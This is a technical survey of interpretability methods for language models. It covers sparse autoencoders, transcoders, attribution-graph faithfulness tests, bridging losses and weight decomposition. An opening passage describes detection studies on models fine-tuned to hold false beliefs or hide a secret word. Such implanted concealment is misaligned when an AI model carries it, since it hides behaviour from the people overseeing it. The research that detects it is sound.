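$$L_{\Delta} = \big\|(b - a) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\, z_{\Delta}\big\|^2$$

The two matrices hold the output vectors for the fine-tuned and base models, and $z_{\Delta}$ contains only the features not reserved for shared concepts. The researchers tested ten models trained to have narrow quirks, such as believing a false fact or hiding a secret word. In each, they found features that changed the relevant behavior when strengthened or weakened. This shows that the features affect the behavior, but not that fine-tuning created them, because a base model may already have a direction that it rarely uses. The researchers therefore made the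 same changes in the base models.

### Paired autoencoders with sparse connections

Joint training can also aim at the connections between features. With ordinary SAEs before and after an MLP, each output feature may depend on nearly every active input feature, which makes the computation hard to follow even if all the features are readable. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train the two SAEs together and penalize these dependencies:

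$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \|y - \hat{y}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2} \sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the MLP's input and output, and $J$ is the Jacobian from the input features to the output features. Unlike Jacobian matching, this penalty pushes the derivatives toward zero. A full table of connections between two dictionaries of 32,000 features each would have about a billion entries per token, but each SAE keeps only $k$ features active, so with $k = 32$ at most 1,024 entries matter. Training a pair took 72 minutes on a very small model, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE.

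In Pythia-410M, the penalty greatly reduced the number of strong connections. The spliced-in loss was only slightly worse, and the features were about as easy to interpret as before. When the penalty was too strong, reconstruction got worse, almost entirely because of the output SAE.

This approach has an advantage over transcoders because the original MLP stays in place between the two SAEs, so a weak connection reflects how the real MLP responds to those features. But the SAEs are trained partly to make these connections weak, and the MLP receives the input SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activation. The pair can lower its penalty by leaving out information that would create many connections. The MLP also behaved more linearly between these features than between those of ordinary SAEs, so the choice of features changes how simple the computation looks.

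### Comparing trained and random networks

Farnik and colleagues repeated the experiment on a copy of the network with random weights, which has learned nothing, to check whether the sparse connections were already in the original network. Some common measures fail this kind of check. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAE features get similar interpretability scores in trained and random networks, so a high score doesn't show that an SAE has found something the network learned.

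Connection sparsity did distinguish the trained network from the random one. The trained network had fewer strong connections, even with ordinary SAEs, and the new penalty made a much larger relative difference in it. If the penalty could impose the same sparsity on any MLP, it should have had a similar effect on both networks, so training the SAEs together seems to have found some real structure. But any improvement in the random network must come from the method, which could also account for some of the sparsity in the trained one.

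It's also unclear how much of the difference comes from the MLP, because randomizing the whole network changes the activations that the SAEs have to describe as well as the computation between them. Randomizing only that MLP and keeping its trained inputs would be a more specific control. A random network would be a useful control for fmxcoders too. Its layers also add to a shared residual stream, so masking might teach features to read several layers there. If functional coherence doubled in a random network, the increase in the trained one would be weak evidence about how the network builds its concepts.

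These comparisons average over thousands of features, so they can't identify which individual connections are real. Farnik and colleagues tested individual pairs by subtracting 1 from an input feature, a large change given a typical value of 2.5. The Jacobian correctly predicted the size of the output feature's response for 97.7% of the pairs. This supports using derivatives to summarize larger changes. However, the researchers fed the MLP reconstructed inputs, so the test doesn't show that the same connections matter when the original network runs on its own activations.

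## Whether interventions on the replacement predict interventions on the network

A more direct test is to make the same change in the replacement and in the original network, then compare their responses. Ameisen and colleagues ran several versions of this test. The results of their case studies mostly matched the attribution graphs' predictions, but the replacement's detailed predictions were much less accurate, especially several layers after the change.

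### Comparing two responses

The test uses the local replacement model, whose error constants make it match the network exactly until someone changes something. It goes as follows:

1. Run both models on a prompt and record their activations.
2. Run them again with the same vector added to the residual stream at one token, keeping the attention patterns fixed.
3. In each model, subtract the recorded activations from the new ones. The difference is that model's response.
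4. Compare the two responses at each later layer.

If $\Delta$ is the network's response and $\hat{\Delta}$ is the replacement's, the two usual scores are

$$\text{cosine similarity} = \frac{\Delta \cdot \hat{\Delta}}{\|\Delta\|\,\|\hat{\Delta}\|}, \qquad \text{normalized error} = \frac{\|\hat{\Delta} - \Delta\|^2}{\|\Delta\|^2}$$

Suppose the network's activations change by (3, 4) and the replacement's by (6, 8). Both responses point the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1. But the replacement's response is twice as long as the network's, so its normalized error is also 1, the same as if it hadn't responded at all.

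Ameisen and colleagues tried adding three kinds of vector: random vectors, the directions that CLT features read, and the changes that result from altering an earlier feature. They consider the last kind the most realistic. Random vectors may point in directions the network hardly uses, and the replacement is most sensitive to the directions that its features read.

One layer after the change, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized error about 0.4. Two responses of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the replacement's response at this layer could well be the right size and wrong only in direction.

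A cosine similarity of 0.8 may be less impressive than it sounds, because the residual stream carries the added vector forward in both models, whatever the MLPs do. If the added vector has length 4 and the network's next MLP responds with a vector of length 3 at right angles to it, the total change has length 5. A replacement whose MLP stand-in didn't respond would still score 4/5 = 0.8 on the residual stream, with an error of 9/25 = 0.36. Real responses needn't be at right angles, but the example shows why the scores need a baseline, such as a replacement with frozen MLP outputs.

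The replacement's responses diverged further from the network's with each layer. Their directions drifted apart gradually, but the size of the replacement's response could become completely wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the local replacement model uses fixed normalization denominators. The original network divides by the current length of the residual stream, which restrains a response that grows too large. With fixed denominators, a response that grows 20% too large at every layer ends up about six times too large after ten layers. If they are right, the errors in size come more from how researchers build the local model than from the CLT's features. This explanation accounts less well for the errors in direction.

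Larger dictionaries were slightly worse at predicting the direction of an intervention's effect and clearly worse at predicting its size, even though they had lower reconstruction error and better graph scores. Similarly, in the MOLT experiments, the Jacobians of per-layer transcoders matched the MLP's less well as the transcoders grew.

### What the per-layer comparison implies

Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar cosine scores to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Their normalized error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest per-layer transcoders it then grew slightly faster than in the CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues think CLTs may have an advantage over longer distances because their features write directly to later layers, so a response passes through fewer steps.

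This is evidence against the idea that sharing features across layers makes a replacement much less faithful. The test should be able to detect skipped steps like the one in the Boolean network, where changing an intermediate value had no effect on the CLT's answer. If CLTs for language models often skipped steps this way, their later layers should respond too little to interventions, and the CLTs should score worse than per-layer transcoders.

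The comparison is still too coarse to rule out a loss of faithfulness from joint training. An average over many changes could hide a minority of cases where the CLT skips a step that matters, such as the "Texas" step in a question about Dallas. If the residual stream accounts for much of the 0.8 in both replacements, a real difference between them would also look smaller than it is. Per-layer transcoders have faults too, such as the datapoint features in Olah's toy model, so similar scores could mean that both replacements are about equally unfaithful for different reasons.

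### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

It's easy to intervene on a feature of a per-layer transcoder. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* computes

$$\Delta = W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the feature activations before and after the change, and adds the result to the output of the one MLP that the transcoder stands in for.

A CLT feature writes to many MLPs, often mostly to later ones. In public CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features that didn't resemble a neuron generally had over 80% of their output vectors' length in layers after the one they read. Intervening only at the first layer such a feature writes to would leave out most of what it writes.

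Another way to intervene is to run the network and make the feature's change at every layer it writes to, but this can count the same effect twice. Suppose a CLT feature writes 2 to layer 2's output and 1 to layer 3's. In the network, layer 3 produces its 1 by reading what layer 2 wrote and adding half that amount. Removing the feature means subtracting 2 at layer 2 and 1 at layer 3. The first subtraction already lowers layer 3's output by 1, and the second lowers it by another 1. The total falls by 4, although the feature contributed only 3. This excess can compound over many layers.

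If layer 3 had computed its 1 from the prompt without using layer 2's output, subtracting at both layers would have been correct. So whether the method counts twice depends on whether layer 3 uses layer 2's output, and the CLT's weights don't show whether it does.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid the problem with "constrained patching". They choose a range of layers and compute each MLP output in that range in advance by taking the recorded output and changing only the feature's contribution. They then hold the MLP outputs at these values and run the later layers normally. In the example, patching over layers 2 and 3 this way lowers the total by exactly 3.

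The disadvantage is that the MLPs within the range can't respond to the change. A short range leaves out some of what the feature writes, but a long one prevents the responses the researchers want to observe. For example, their 18-layer model completes an invented organization's name with the acronym "DAG". In the graph, features for the word "Analytics" act mainly through other features at layer 13 and later. The effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features should therefore level off before the range reaches layer 13, then shrink as the range covers the layers that ought to respond.

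"Iterative patching" recomputes the CLT's features layer by layer, which allows responses within the range. But these responses come from the replacement, not from the network's own MLPs, and errors build up as the CLT repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations. This makes the method less useful for testing whether the graph matches the network.

### Which predictions can fail

Suppose an attribution graph shows that feature A excites feature B, B excites C, and C promotes a certain word. If researchers suppress A in the original network, B's activation will almost certainly fall, even if the network makes no use of B. This is because B's activation depends on what earlier features write along the direction B reads, and suppressing A removes A's contribution. With frozen attention, little could prevent the fall, and if the patched range ends at the layer B reads, it is guaranteed.

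Checking whether C and the word also change is much more informative, because the network's own layers have to pass the effect on. Ameisen and colleagues point out that these knock-on effects are the nontrivial part of the test.

The researchers also have to measure the effects in the original network. Mazur and colleagues note that an experiment inside the local replacement model would always agree with the graph, because the graph was derived from that model. Šekrst and Geld argue that a misleading CLT would tend to predict effects that do not appear in the original network's answers.

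Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph, one at a time, on 20 prompts and recorded how the activations of later features changed in the original network. They compared these changes with each feature's influence on later features in the graph, summed over direct and indirect paths. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.72. In the three examples they plotted, few pairs of features had a large influence in the graph but no effect in the network, or the reverse.

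This is good evidence that the graphs identify which features affect each other most, but the correlation ignores two kinds of mistake. It compares only rankings, so a graph that overestimated every effect tenfold would get the same score. It also uses absolute values, so showing that one feature excites another when it actually inhibits it wouldn't lower the score. And since each intervention held the MLPs fixed from the feature's layer to two layers later, nearby features could respond only to the direct effects that are almost guaranteed. A correlation for distant pairs alone would be a stricter test.

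Another result from the same prompts supports the indirect paths more clearly. Ameisen and colleagues removed features and measured how much the network's predictions changed. A feature's total influence predicted the size of the change better than its direct connection to the output, which ignores all intermediate steps. Both predicted it better than the feature's activation did.

Mazur and colleagues ran a similar test with per-layer transcoders on the image generator FLUX.1, using the 30 most influential features in each of 86 graphs. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.68 for graphs that explain image features and 0.55 for those that explain text features. They consider the first figure comparable to the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues found. The networks and tests differ too much for the comparison to show which type of transcoder is more faithful. For example, Mazur and colleagues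 let the rest of the network run normally after removing a feature, while Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns.

The text graphs left much less of the input to their features unexplained than the image graphs did, but they predicted the ranking of effects less well. A graph with less unexplained input is therefore not necessarily better at predicting interventions. Most of the disagreement in the text graphs came from weaker connections, where pairs with similar predicted influence had effects that differed by a factor of ten or more. The ordinary correlation, which depends mostly on the strongest connections, was almost the same for both kinds of graph (0.74 and 0.77).

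### Why the case studies look better

In one successful case study, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and the graph shows one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph predicted, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, while the same reasoning would suggest 92. The graph predicted which part of the answer would change but didn't reliably predict the new digit.

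These experiments are easier to pass than the quantitative tests, partly because the researchers usually change a whole group of related features, called a supernode, at once. For instance, three features respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts, and all three help produce the "D" in the acronym. If the graph gives one of them the wrong role, the other two may still produce the expected effect.

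The interventions are also stronger than removing a feature, because the researchers normally reverse each feature's activation and sometimes go further. Reversing the single feature that promotes an "A" as the second letter of the acronym had only a minor effect, so they set it to five times its normal activation in the opposite direction.

There is a reasonable argument for reversing features instead of setting them to zero. Suppose the network represents a concept with a strength of 10, and the CLT's features capture only 4 of it. Setting those features to zero leaves 6, which may be enough for the network to behave normally. Reversing them to −4 leaves 2. But a large intervention can put the network into states it never normally reaches, where a change in the output is weak evidence of how the network computed the original answer.

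Finally, the researchers try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. The best of several results will look better than a typical one, even if the graph is wrong about which layers matter. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this validation is "very coarse" and that their graphs make much finer predictions, including the effect of any feature at any layer on any other feature.

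*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) addresses part of this problem by making the choice of interventions part of the claim. It compares matched changes in a network and in a simpler model meant to explain it. In one example, the changes swap some of the network's internal values, and a single setting controls how severe the swaps are. Scores at settings of 0.1 and 0.5 support different claims, the first about mild swaps and the second about severe ones. By this standard, reversing a group of features at five times their normal strength doesn't show what removing just one of them would do.

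The case studies are consistent with the poor scores over many layers. To predict that suppressing "Digital" will weaken "DAG", a graph only needs to get the main path and its sign right. The effect then propagates through the original network, so the replacement's errors can't accumulate. A faithful replacement would have to reproduce the whole response on its own.

### Features that do nothing on their own

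Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, changed features one at a time in the same two public CLTs that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined. One task was to complete sentences such as "Arthur and Ruby had a long argument, and afterwards Ruby said to" with the right name. In Gemma 2 2B, about 5,190 features were active per prompt, counting a feature once for each token where it was active, but only about 185 had any measurable effect on their own. In Llama 3.2 1B, about 255 of 4,188 did. So roughly 95% of the active features seemed to have no effect when changed individually.

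The researchers attribute this to redundancy and compensation within the CLT. They also ranked features by a gradient-based estimate, which multiplies what each feature writes by the output's sensitivity to it. They then kept only the top features from each ranking and measured the KL divergence from the original network's predictions. These are the results for the name task in Gemma 2 2B, where lower is better:

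| Features kept | Ranked by changing one at a time | Ranked by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| 800 | 0.64 | 0.15 |

Changing features one at a time found the 50 most important slightly better, but it gave almost no information about the rest. The gradient ranking shows that hundreds of other features matter when they act together. If a feature has a nonzero gradient, changing it must affect the output at least slightly, so many of the effects recorded as zero were probably too small to register. Others may have been zero because the feature had the same activation in the altered prompt used for comparison, so swapping the two values changed nothing.

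To measure how two features work together, Chen, He and Mesgarani compare their joint effect with their separate ones:

$$\text{Syn}(a, b) = M(\{a, b\}) - M(\{a\}) - M(\{b\})$$

where $M$ is how much of the network's normal behavior the features restore. One feature responds to words starting with "J" and another to the name "Jacob". Their score was −0.375, so together they restored less than the sum of their separate effects, as one would expect if they carry much of the same information. The "J" feature had a positive score of 0.156 with a later feature that recognizes given names.

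A backup like this could exist in the network itself, which may well detect "Jacob" in more than one way. The CLT could also have created the backup by splitting one detector into two. Chen, He and Mesgarani suggest that the "Jacob" feature might be an overfitted backup that arose when the CLT learned to reconstruct the network. Removing one feature would have little effect in either case, but the two features would correspond to two real mechanisms only if the network itself had the backup.

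Splitting is common. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no CLT feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger CLTs had narrower features. This is a legitimate reason to test groups of features, even though testing groups is more lenient than testing single features.

The low number of effective features is therefore only weak evidence that CLTs are unfaithful. The evidence would be much stronger if the ineffective features had a large role in the graphs, but Ameisen and colleagues found few such cases in their plots. A small fraction of the active features also explains most of the output in their graphs, and pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the explained behavior by 20%. To tell redundancy from unfaithfulness, researchers could remove from the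 original network all the features that supposedly do the same job. If the features are backups for each other, removing them all should produce the predicted effect. If it doesn't, either the graph is wrong or the network has another backup that the CLT missed.

### Cutting the hand-off between two layers

None of these tests directly shows whether a CLT has skipped a step. The researchers who built the Boolean network proposed one that does, which blocks a single later layer from reading an earlier layer's output. That output stays in the residual stream, so everything else can still use it.

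Cutting the connection between the two MLPs in the Boolean network makes the second MLP read zeros instead of the four intermediate values, so the answer $i$ falls to 0 even when both XORs are true. In the CLT that skipped the intermediate step, $i$ stays at 1, so the CLT fails to predict the effect of the intervention. Per-layer transcoders predict it correctly because their second layer also reads the intermediate values.

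In a language model, researchers could subtract an earlier feature's contribution from the input of one later MLP, then check whether that MLP still writes what the CLT credits to the earlier feature. There are three main possibilities:

| How the network works | Effect of cutting the hand-off | What a single CLT feature hides |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers build the same feature from earlier information | The later layer still writes it | Nothing important |
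| The later layer amplifies what the earlier one wrote | The later contribution disappears, but the earlier one remains in the same direction | Repetition |
| The later layer computes something new from it | The new result disappears | A real step |

Researchers can't distinguish amplification from a new computation using the cut alone, because the later layer's contribution disappears in both cases. They also need to compare the directions in which the two layers write.

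The test is harder to interpret in real networks. The later layer may get the same information from several earlier layers or through attention, so cutting one connection might have no effect even though the step is real. The altered input may also be unlike anything the MLP normally receives, and the direction to subtract usually comes from a transcoder, which may have got it wrong. Still, the test targets the specific fault that CLTs are suspected of, and the direction could come from a per-layer transcoder so that the CLT isn't used to check itself. The researchers demonstrated the cut only in their Boolean network, and their evidence from language models comes from other methods.

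### Networks with known circuits

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that no established method yields provably correct circuits for real transformers, so results on ordinary language models can't be checked against a known answer. The paper therefore uses InterpBench, a collection of artificial networks whose circuits are known because researchers designed them. They use a compiler called Tracr to turn a short program into the weights of a transformer, then train a second transformer to carry out the same steps with weights that look more like those of an ordinary network.

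*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* applied this training to 30 more programs and kept the 8 networks that passed its checks. It used them to evaluate methods for locating circuits, not to test CLTs. They would suit a test of CLTs well, because researchers could cut each known hand-off and see whether a CLT predicts the result. These networks have several steps and include attention, which the Boolean network lacks. If a CLT skipped their steps, that would show that the problem isn't limited to a single handmade example. A CLT that did well on them could still fail on a language model, whose computations are much richer.

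Researchers partly know the circuit GPT-2 uses to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The neurons they identified in 2023 promote years after the starting year, whatever that year is. In Goodfire's CLT, by contrast, the feature that contributed most to the answer "18" mainly promotes years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it can promote 62 even when the starting year is 90. Another influential feature promotes small numbers, which seems to work against the task.

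Goodfire calculated these effects from what each feature writes, without removing any features from GPT-2. The researchers suggest the odd results may come from looking at features one at a time, when the correct behavior depends on several acting together. They could test this by suppressing the features in GPT-2, separately and in groups, and checking whether its preference for later years changes as the CLT predicts.

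## Training parts to work in any combination

A stand-in can learn to correct another stand-in's error only if the error is reliably there. If a stand-in sometimes has to work beside the original layers, or with other parts of the replacement missing, a correction that helps in one arrangement does harm in another. Researchers have used this idea by training stand-ins in mixtures of real and replaced layers, and by splitting a network's weights into small pieces and switching many of them off during training. Both methods train many parts at once under a loss on the final output, so they also help show whether joint training itself causes compensation.

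### Why mixtures help

In the two-layer example of compensation, the first MLP adds $2x$ and the second adds half of what it reads, so the output is $4.5x$. Let the early stand-in add $ax$ and the late one add $b$ times what it reads. If training always uses both stand-ins, the output is right whenever $(1+a)(1+b) = 4.5$. The values $a = 0$ and $b = 3.5$ satisfy this as well as the network's own values do. Training with one stand-in and one original layer adds two more conditions:

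$$1.5\,(1 + a) = 4.5, \qquad 3\,(1 + b) = 4.5$$

Now only the network's own values, $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$, give the right output in every arrangement.

Some compensation can survive if a stand-in can't be accurate. Suppose the sparsity penalty again holds the early stand-in at $1.8x$. Then no single value of $b$ gives the correct output with both the early stand-in and the original early layer. If training weights the two squared errors equally, the best value is 0.55, about halfway between the faithful 0.5 and the 0.607 that fully corrects the early error. The output is then 3.3% too high with only the late stand-in in place and 3.6% too low with both stand-ins.

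A network with $L$ layers has $2^L$ possible mixtures of real and replaced layers. Four layers give 16 mixtures, but 28 layers give about 268 million, so researchers have to sample the mixtures or choose a small set.

### Bridges between a dense and a sparse network

One such set comes from research on a different kind of readable model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while keeping most of their weights at zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The sparse models' circuits for simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary "dense" model with the same loss.

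Studying a sparse model trained this way explains only that model. Starting from an existing model doesn't solve the problem if training only has to preserve performance. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) made GPT-2's attention sparse through further training, and the resulting circuits overlapped with the original ones by only 40% to 50%. The training was meant to reorganize the computation, so the low overlap isn't a failure there, but it would be in a replacement meant to explain GPT-2.

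Gao and colleagues therefore tied a sparse model to an existing dense one with "bridges". Before every attention and MLP block, an encoder $f_i$ translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder $g_i$ translates them back. One loss term penalizes translation errors. Two others, the bridging losses, start a prediction in one model and finish it in the other:

$$L_{d \to s} = \sum_i \text{KL}\Big(y^d,\; (S_L \circ \dots \circ S_i \circ f_i)(h_i^d)\Big)$$

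$$L_{s \to d} = \sum_i \text{KL}\Big(y^d,\; (D_L \circ \dots \circ D_i \circ g_i)(h_i^s)\Big)$$

Here $h_i^d$ and $h_i^s$ are the dense and sparse models' activations before block $i$, $D_i$ and $S_i$ are the blocks, and $y^d$ is the dense model's normal prediction. The small circles mean applying the functions from right to left. The formulas leave out the last step, which turns activations into token probabilities.

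Each of these hybrids switches between the models only once. Gao and colleagues describe this as a first-order approximation to training on all $2^L$ combinations. If each layer is taken whole from one model or the other, a four-layer network has 14 combinations that use both models, and 6 of them switch once. A 28-layer network has about 268 million such combinations, of which 54 switch once.

They tried the bridges on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they found a channel that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, changed its value, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change for a task about colons and line breaks had a weaker effect.

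The effects appeared in the original network, which is encouraging. But the researchers, who call the results preliminary, chose both channels by hand, and changing the answer doesn't show that the two models process the information in the same steps.

### Adapters for reasoning models

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* applies bridging losses to much larger networks. It examines what changes when developers fine-tune a base model into a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before answering. It covers a pair of 28-layer models with 7 billion parameters each and a pair of 64-layer models with 32 billion each.

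The replacement keeps the reasoning model's attention but uses the base model's MLPs. At each layer a transcoder $T$, called an adapter, supplies the difference:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{reasoning}}(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x)$$

All the adapters train together, and each receives a residual stream that contains the errors of earlier ones. The loss combines the KL divergence at the output, the error in the activations at every layer, the two bridging losses and a sparsity penalty. The bridges need no encoders or decoders here, because the replacement and the reasoning model use the same residual stream. To save computation, each training step uses one randomly chosen layer for the switch. Even so, the output and bridging losses roughly triple the computation needed for training.

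The table shows how often the most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's, for the smaller pair.

| Model | Different top token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with base MLPs, no adapters | 28.5% |
| With adapters, L0 of 0.1 | 13.6% |
| With adapters, L0 of 10 | 9.2% |
| Base MLPs fine-tuned directly, no sparsity | 8.5% |

The last row is a rough limit on what adapters could achieve, since the training text came from a different reasoning model. The sparsest adapters close about three-quarters of the gap between no adapters and this limit, and the densest close almost all of it.

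These figures look much better than those for ordinary transcoders, but modeling a difference is far easier than modeling a whole MLP. An adapter that outputs nothing leaves a working MLP in place, and the hybrid still agrees with the reasoning model on 71.5% of tokens, whereas a transcoder that outputs nothing deletes the MLP. The adapters need 10 or fewer active features, while ordinary transcoders typically need 20 to 200. The adapters' errors are also small, which leaves less for later adapters to correct. Their success is therefore weak evidence that bridging losses would keep ordinary transcoders faithful.

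### Replacing only some of the layers

To check whether later adapters make up for earlier errors, the paper uses adapters in only the first $k$ layers, the last $k$ layers, or a single layer. The divergence from the reasoning model's predictions fell steadily as fewer adapters were in place. The paper takes this as a sign that each adapter approximates its own layer and doesn't compensate for earlier errors.

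This test is sensible because the fully compensating stand-in in the two-layer example would fail it. Its output is exact with both layers replaced but 6.7% too low with only the early one replaced. The results for single layers are the most convincing, because replacing one layer in the middle involves two switches between models. Replacing the first or last $k$ layers involves only one, which is what the bridging losses train for.

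Still, the test can miss weak compensation. A late adapter might correct part of an earlier error and add a larger error of its own. The divergence would then rise with every adapter added, just as it would without any compensation.

A run without the bridging losses gives more direct evidence that these losses matter. The activations stayed accurate, but the predictions of partly replaced networks got worse, especially when adapters replaced the last $k$ layers. Those adapters were reading the reasoning model's own activations, whereas throughout training their inputs had contained the earlier adapters' errors. They may well have come to depend on those errors, much as the error-propagating transcoders in the four-layer network seem to have done.

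However, this comparison changes two things at once. The output loss and the two bridging losses had equal weights, so removing the bridging losses also removed two of the three terms that reward correct predictions. A fairer comparison would give the remaining output term three times the weight.

The adapters also let researchers test the same intervention on the replacement and on the network. About 5,600 of the 229,000 adapter features appeared to produce hesitation, such as writing "Wait" before reconsidering an answer. Removing them from the replacement cut the length of its answers by more than half, without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Subtracting their contributions from the real reasoning model also shortened its answers, but reduced accuracy somewhat more.

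But subtracting the features in the real model worked only at half strength, and at full strength the text became incoherent. If the replacement had closely matched the real model, full subtraction should have had about the same effect in both. So these features do affect hesitation in the real model, but the replacement poorly predicted the effect of removing thousands of them at once.

### Splitting up the weights

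Transcoders replace an MLP with a function of a different form. The method that Bushnaq and colleagues compared with them, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits up the network's own weight matrices instead:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each term $U_c V_c^{\top}$ is a rank-one part that reads a single direction, $V_c$, and writes a single direction, $U_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact, and a penalty keeps $\Delta$ small. With everything switched on, the replacement is the original network. The method also covers attention, which transcoders leave unexplained. In the four-layer language model, Bushnaq and colleagues split 24 matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 were still in use at the end of training.

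A separate network, trained at the same time, estimates how much each part matters at each token. It reads the original network's activations and gives each part a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1. Penalties push these values toward 0, and on average 205 parts per token had a value above it. Training then multiplies each part by a mask:

$$m = g + (1 - g)\,r, \qquad 0 \le r \le 1$$

A part can have any strength from its importance up to 1. A part with an importance of 0.3 can have any strength from 0.3 to 1, one with an importance of 0 can be turned off completely, and one with an importance of 1 always stays fully on. The network's predictions should stay nearly the same whatever the values of $r$. Each training step also applies masks to only a random selection of the matrices, so the parts have to work alongside original layers.

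Bushnaq and colleagues explain why the unimportant parts must be removable in any combination, not just all together. Otherwise, a decomposition could have one component for each training input, built to give the right output on that input when all the others are off. This decomposition would reproduce the training data perfectly without describing anything inside the network, like a transcoder made up entirely of Olah's datapoint features. Masks rule it out because they would often leave components meant for other inputs partly on, which would spoil the output.

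For the same reason, the training loss omits the most obvious arrangement, which keeps only the important parts. Bushnaq and colleagues write that including it would make almost perfect reconstruction trivial, without capturing more of the network's computation. When they tested it, keeping every part with an importance above 0, the network's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. With random masks, which leave the unimportant parts at about half strength on average, the loss rose only to 2.84.

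### The worst combination

Random masks can miss serious faults because many small effects tend to cancel. Suppose 500 unimportant parts each add 0.01 to some quantity and another 500 each subtract 0.01. The total is 0 when all of them are on or all of them are off. Random masks typically shift it by about 0.09, but a mask that removes only the subtracting parts shifts it by 5.

The method therefore also trains against adversarial masks. An optimizer adjusts $r$ to make the predictions as bad as it can, while the decomposition learns to withstand this. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without adversarial masks, an attack could make the predictions worse than random guessing. In an online post, they argue that this result casts doubt on most other methods for finding the parts of a network responsible for a behavior, since those usually test random removals or just look for the largest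 set of parts they can remove.

The full method was fairly stable across the three ways of splicing, raising loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 with errors propagating, with clean inputs and with one layer replaced at a time. The jointly trained transcoders did much worse than the full method when the protocol changed, although the best of them did better than it when tested the way they had been trained.

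If all three figures lie between 0.32 and 0.42, replacing one MLP did almost as much damage as replacing all four. This is puzzling because an imperfect but faithful replacement should do less damage when it covers fewer layers, as was the case with the adapters. Perhaps the parts removed from different layers carry much of the same information, so losing it once does most of the harm. Or the remaining parts may correct some of each other's errors. The loss figures can't distinguish these explanations.

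The decomposition is also much less robust to a longer attack. The table shows the KL divergence from the original predictions after different numbers of adversarial optimizer steps.

| Steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Giving all 50,277 tokens the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so the predictions after 160 steps are far worse than guessing. The attack changed only parts that were supposed to be unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues also made it use the same value of $r$ for a given part across a batch of 128 passages, so that it would expose systematic faults instead of exploiting chance features of one passage.

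They don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack. In a network with superposition, inactive circuits add a little noise that normally cancels out, but a strong enough attack can make it add up, as in the example with 1,000 parts. Ruling this out completely would mean counting nearly every part as important. They suspect much greater robustness is possible, but say they don't know how much is necessary. They suggest requiring robustness to the removals that people are likely to make in practice.

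That standard seems reasonable for editing a network, but it's harder to apply when the goal is to combine explanations of single prompts into an account of the whole network. If one set of parts explains the answer to one prompt and another set explains the answer to a second, both sets together should still give the right answer to each prompt. With thousands of prompts, there are far too many combinations to check, and the attack shows that some fail badly.

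### Joint training without a fixed arrangement

Both methods use joint training. The adapters share one loss, and each adapter's input includes errors from the others. The weight parts train together with the network that estimates their importance, under a loss on the final output. Yet the adapters did not fail when used singly, nor did the weight parts when the splicing protocol changed, so joint training does not always lead to strong compensation.

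A more likely cause of strong compensation is training in one fixed arrangement, because each stand-in can then adapt to particular errors in the others. In the two-layer example, compensation nearly disappears when the errors vary. If the early stand-in's output is $0.2x$ too high as often as it is $0.2x$ too low, and the late stand-in has no information about which, the best late coefficient is 0.493. This is close to the faithful value of 0.5, even though the early errors are as large as before.

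Training on varied arrangements may also keep the activations between layers closer to normal, because it rewards parts for giving the original layers inputs they can use. Pure end-to-end SAEs matched the output of GPT-2 but distorted its later activations. The weight parts were also trained without a loss on activations, but their squared error on activations was 0.41, not much higher than the 0.33 that Bushnaq and colleagues got with such a loss.

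However, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of varied training. The adapters also had small errors from the start and a separate loss on activations. The weight parts keep the network's own nonlinear functions and add up to its weights, which Bushnaq and colleagues consider a more fundamental reason for their stability than the masks. If ordinary transcoders also became stable when trained in random mixtures of real and replaced layers, then training in a fixed arrangement would be the main cause of their earlier failures.

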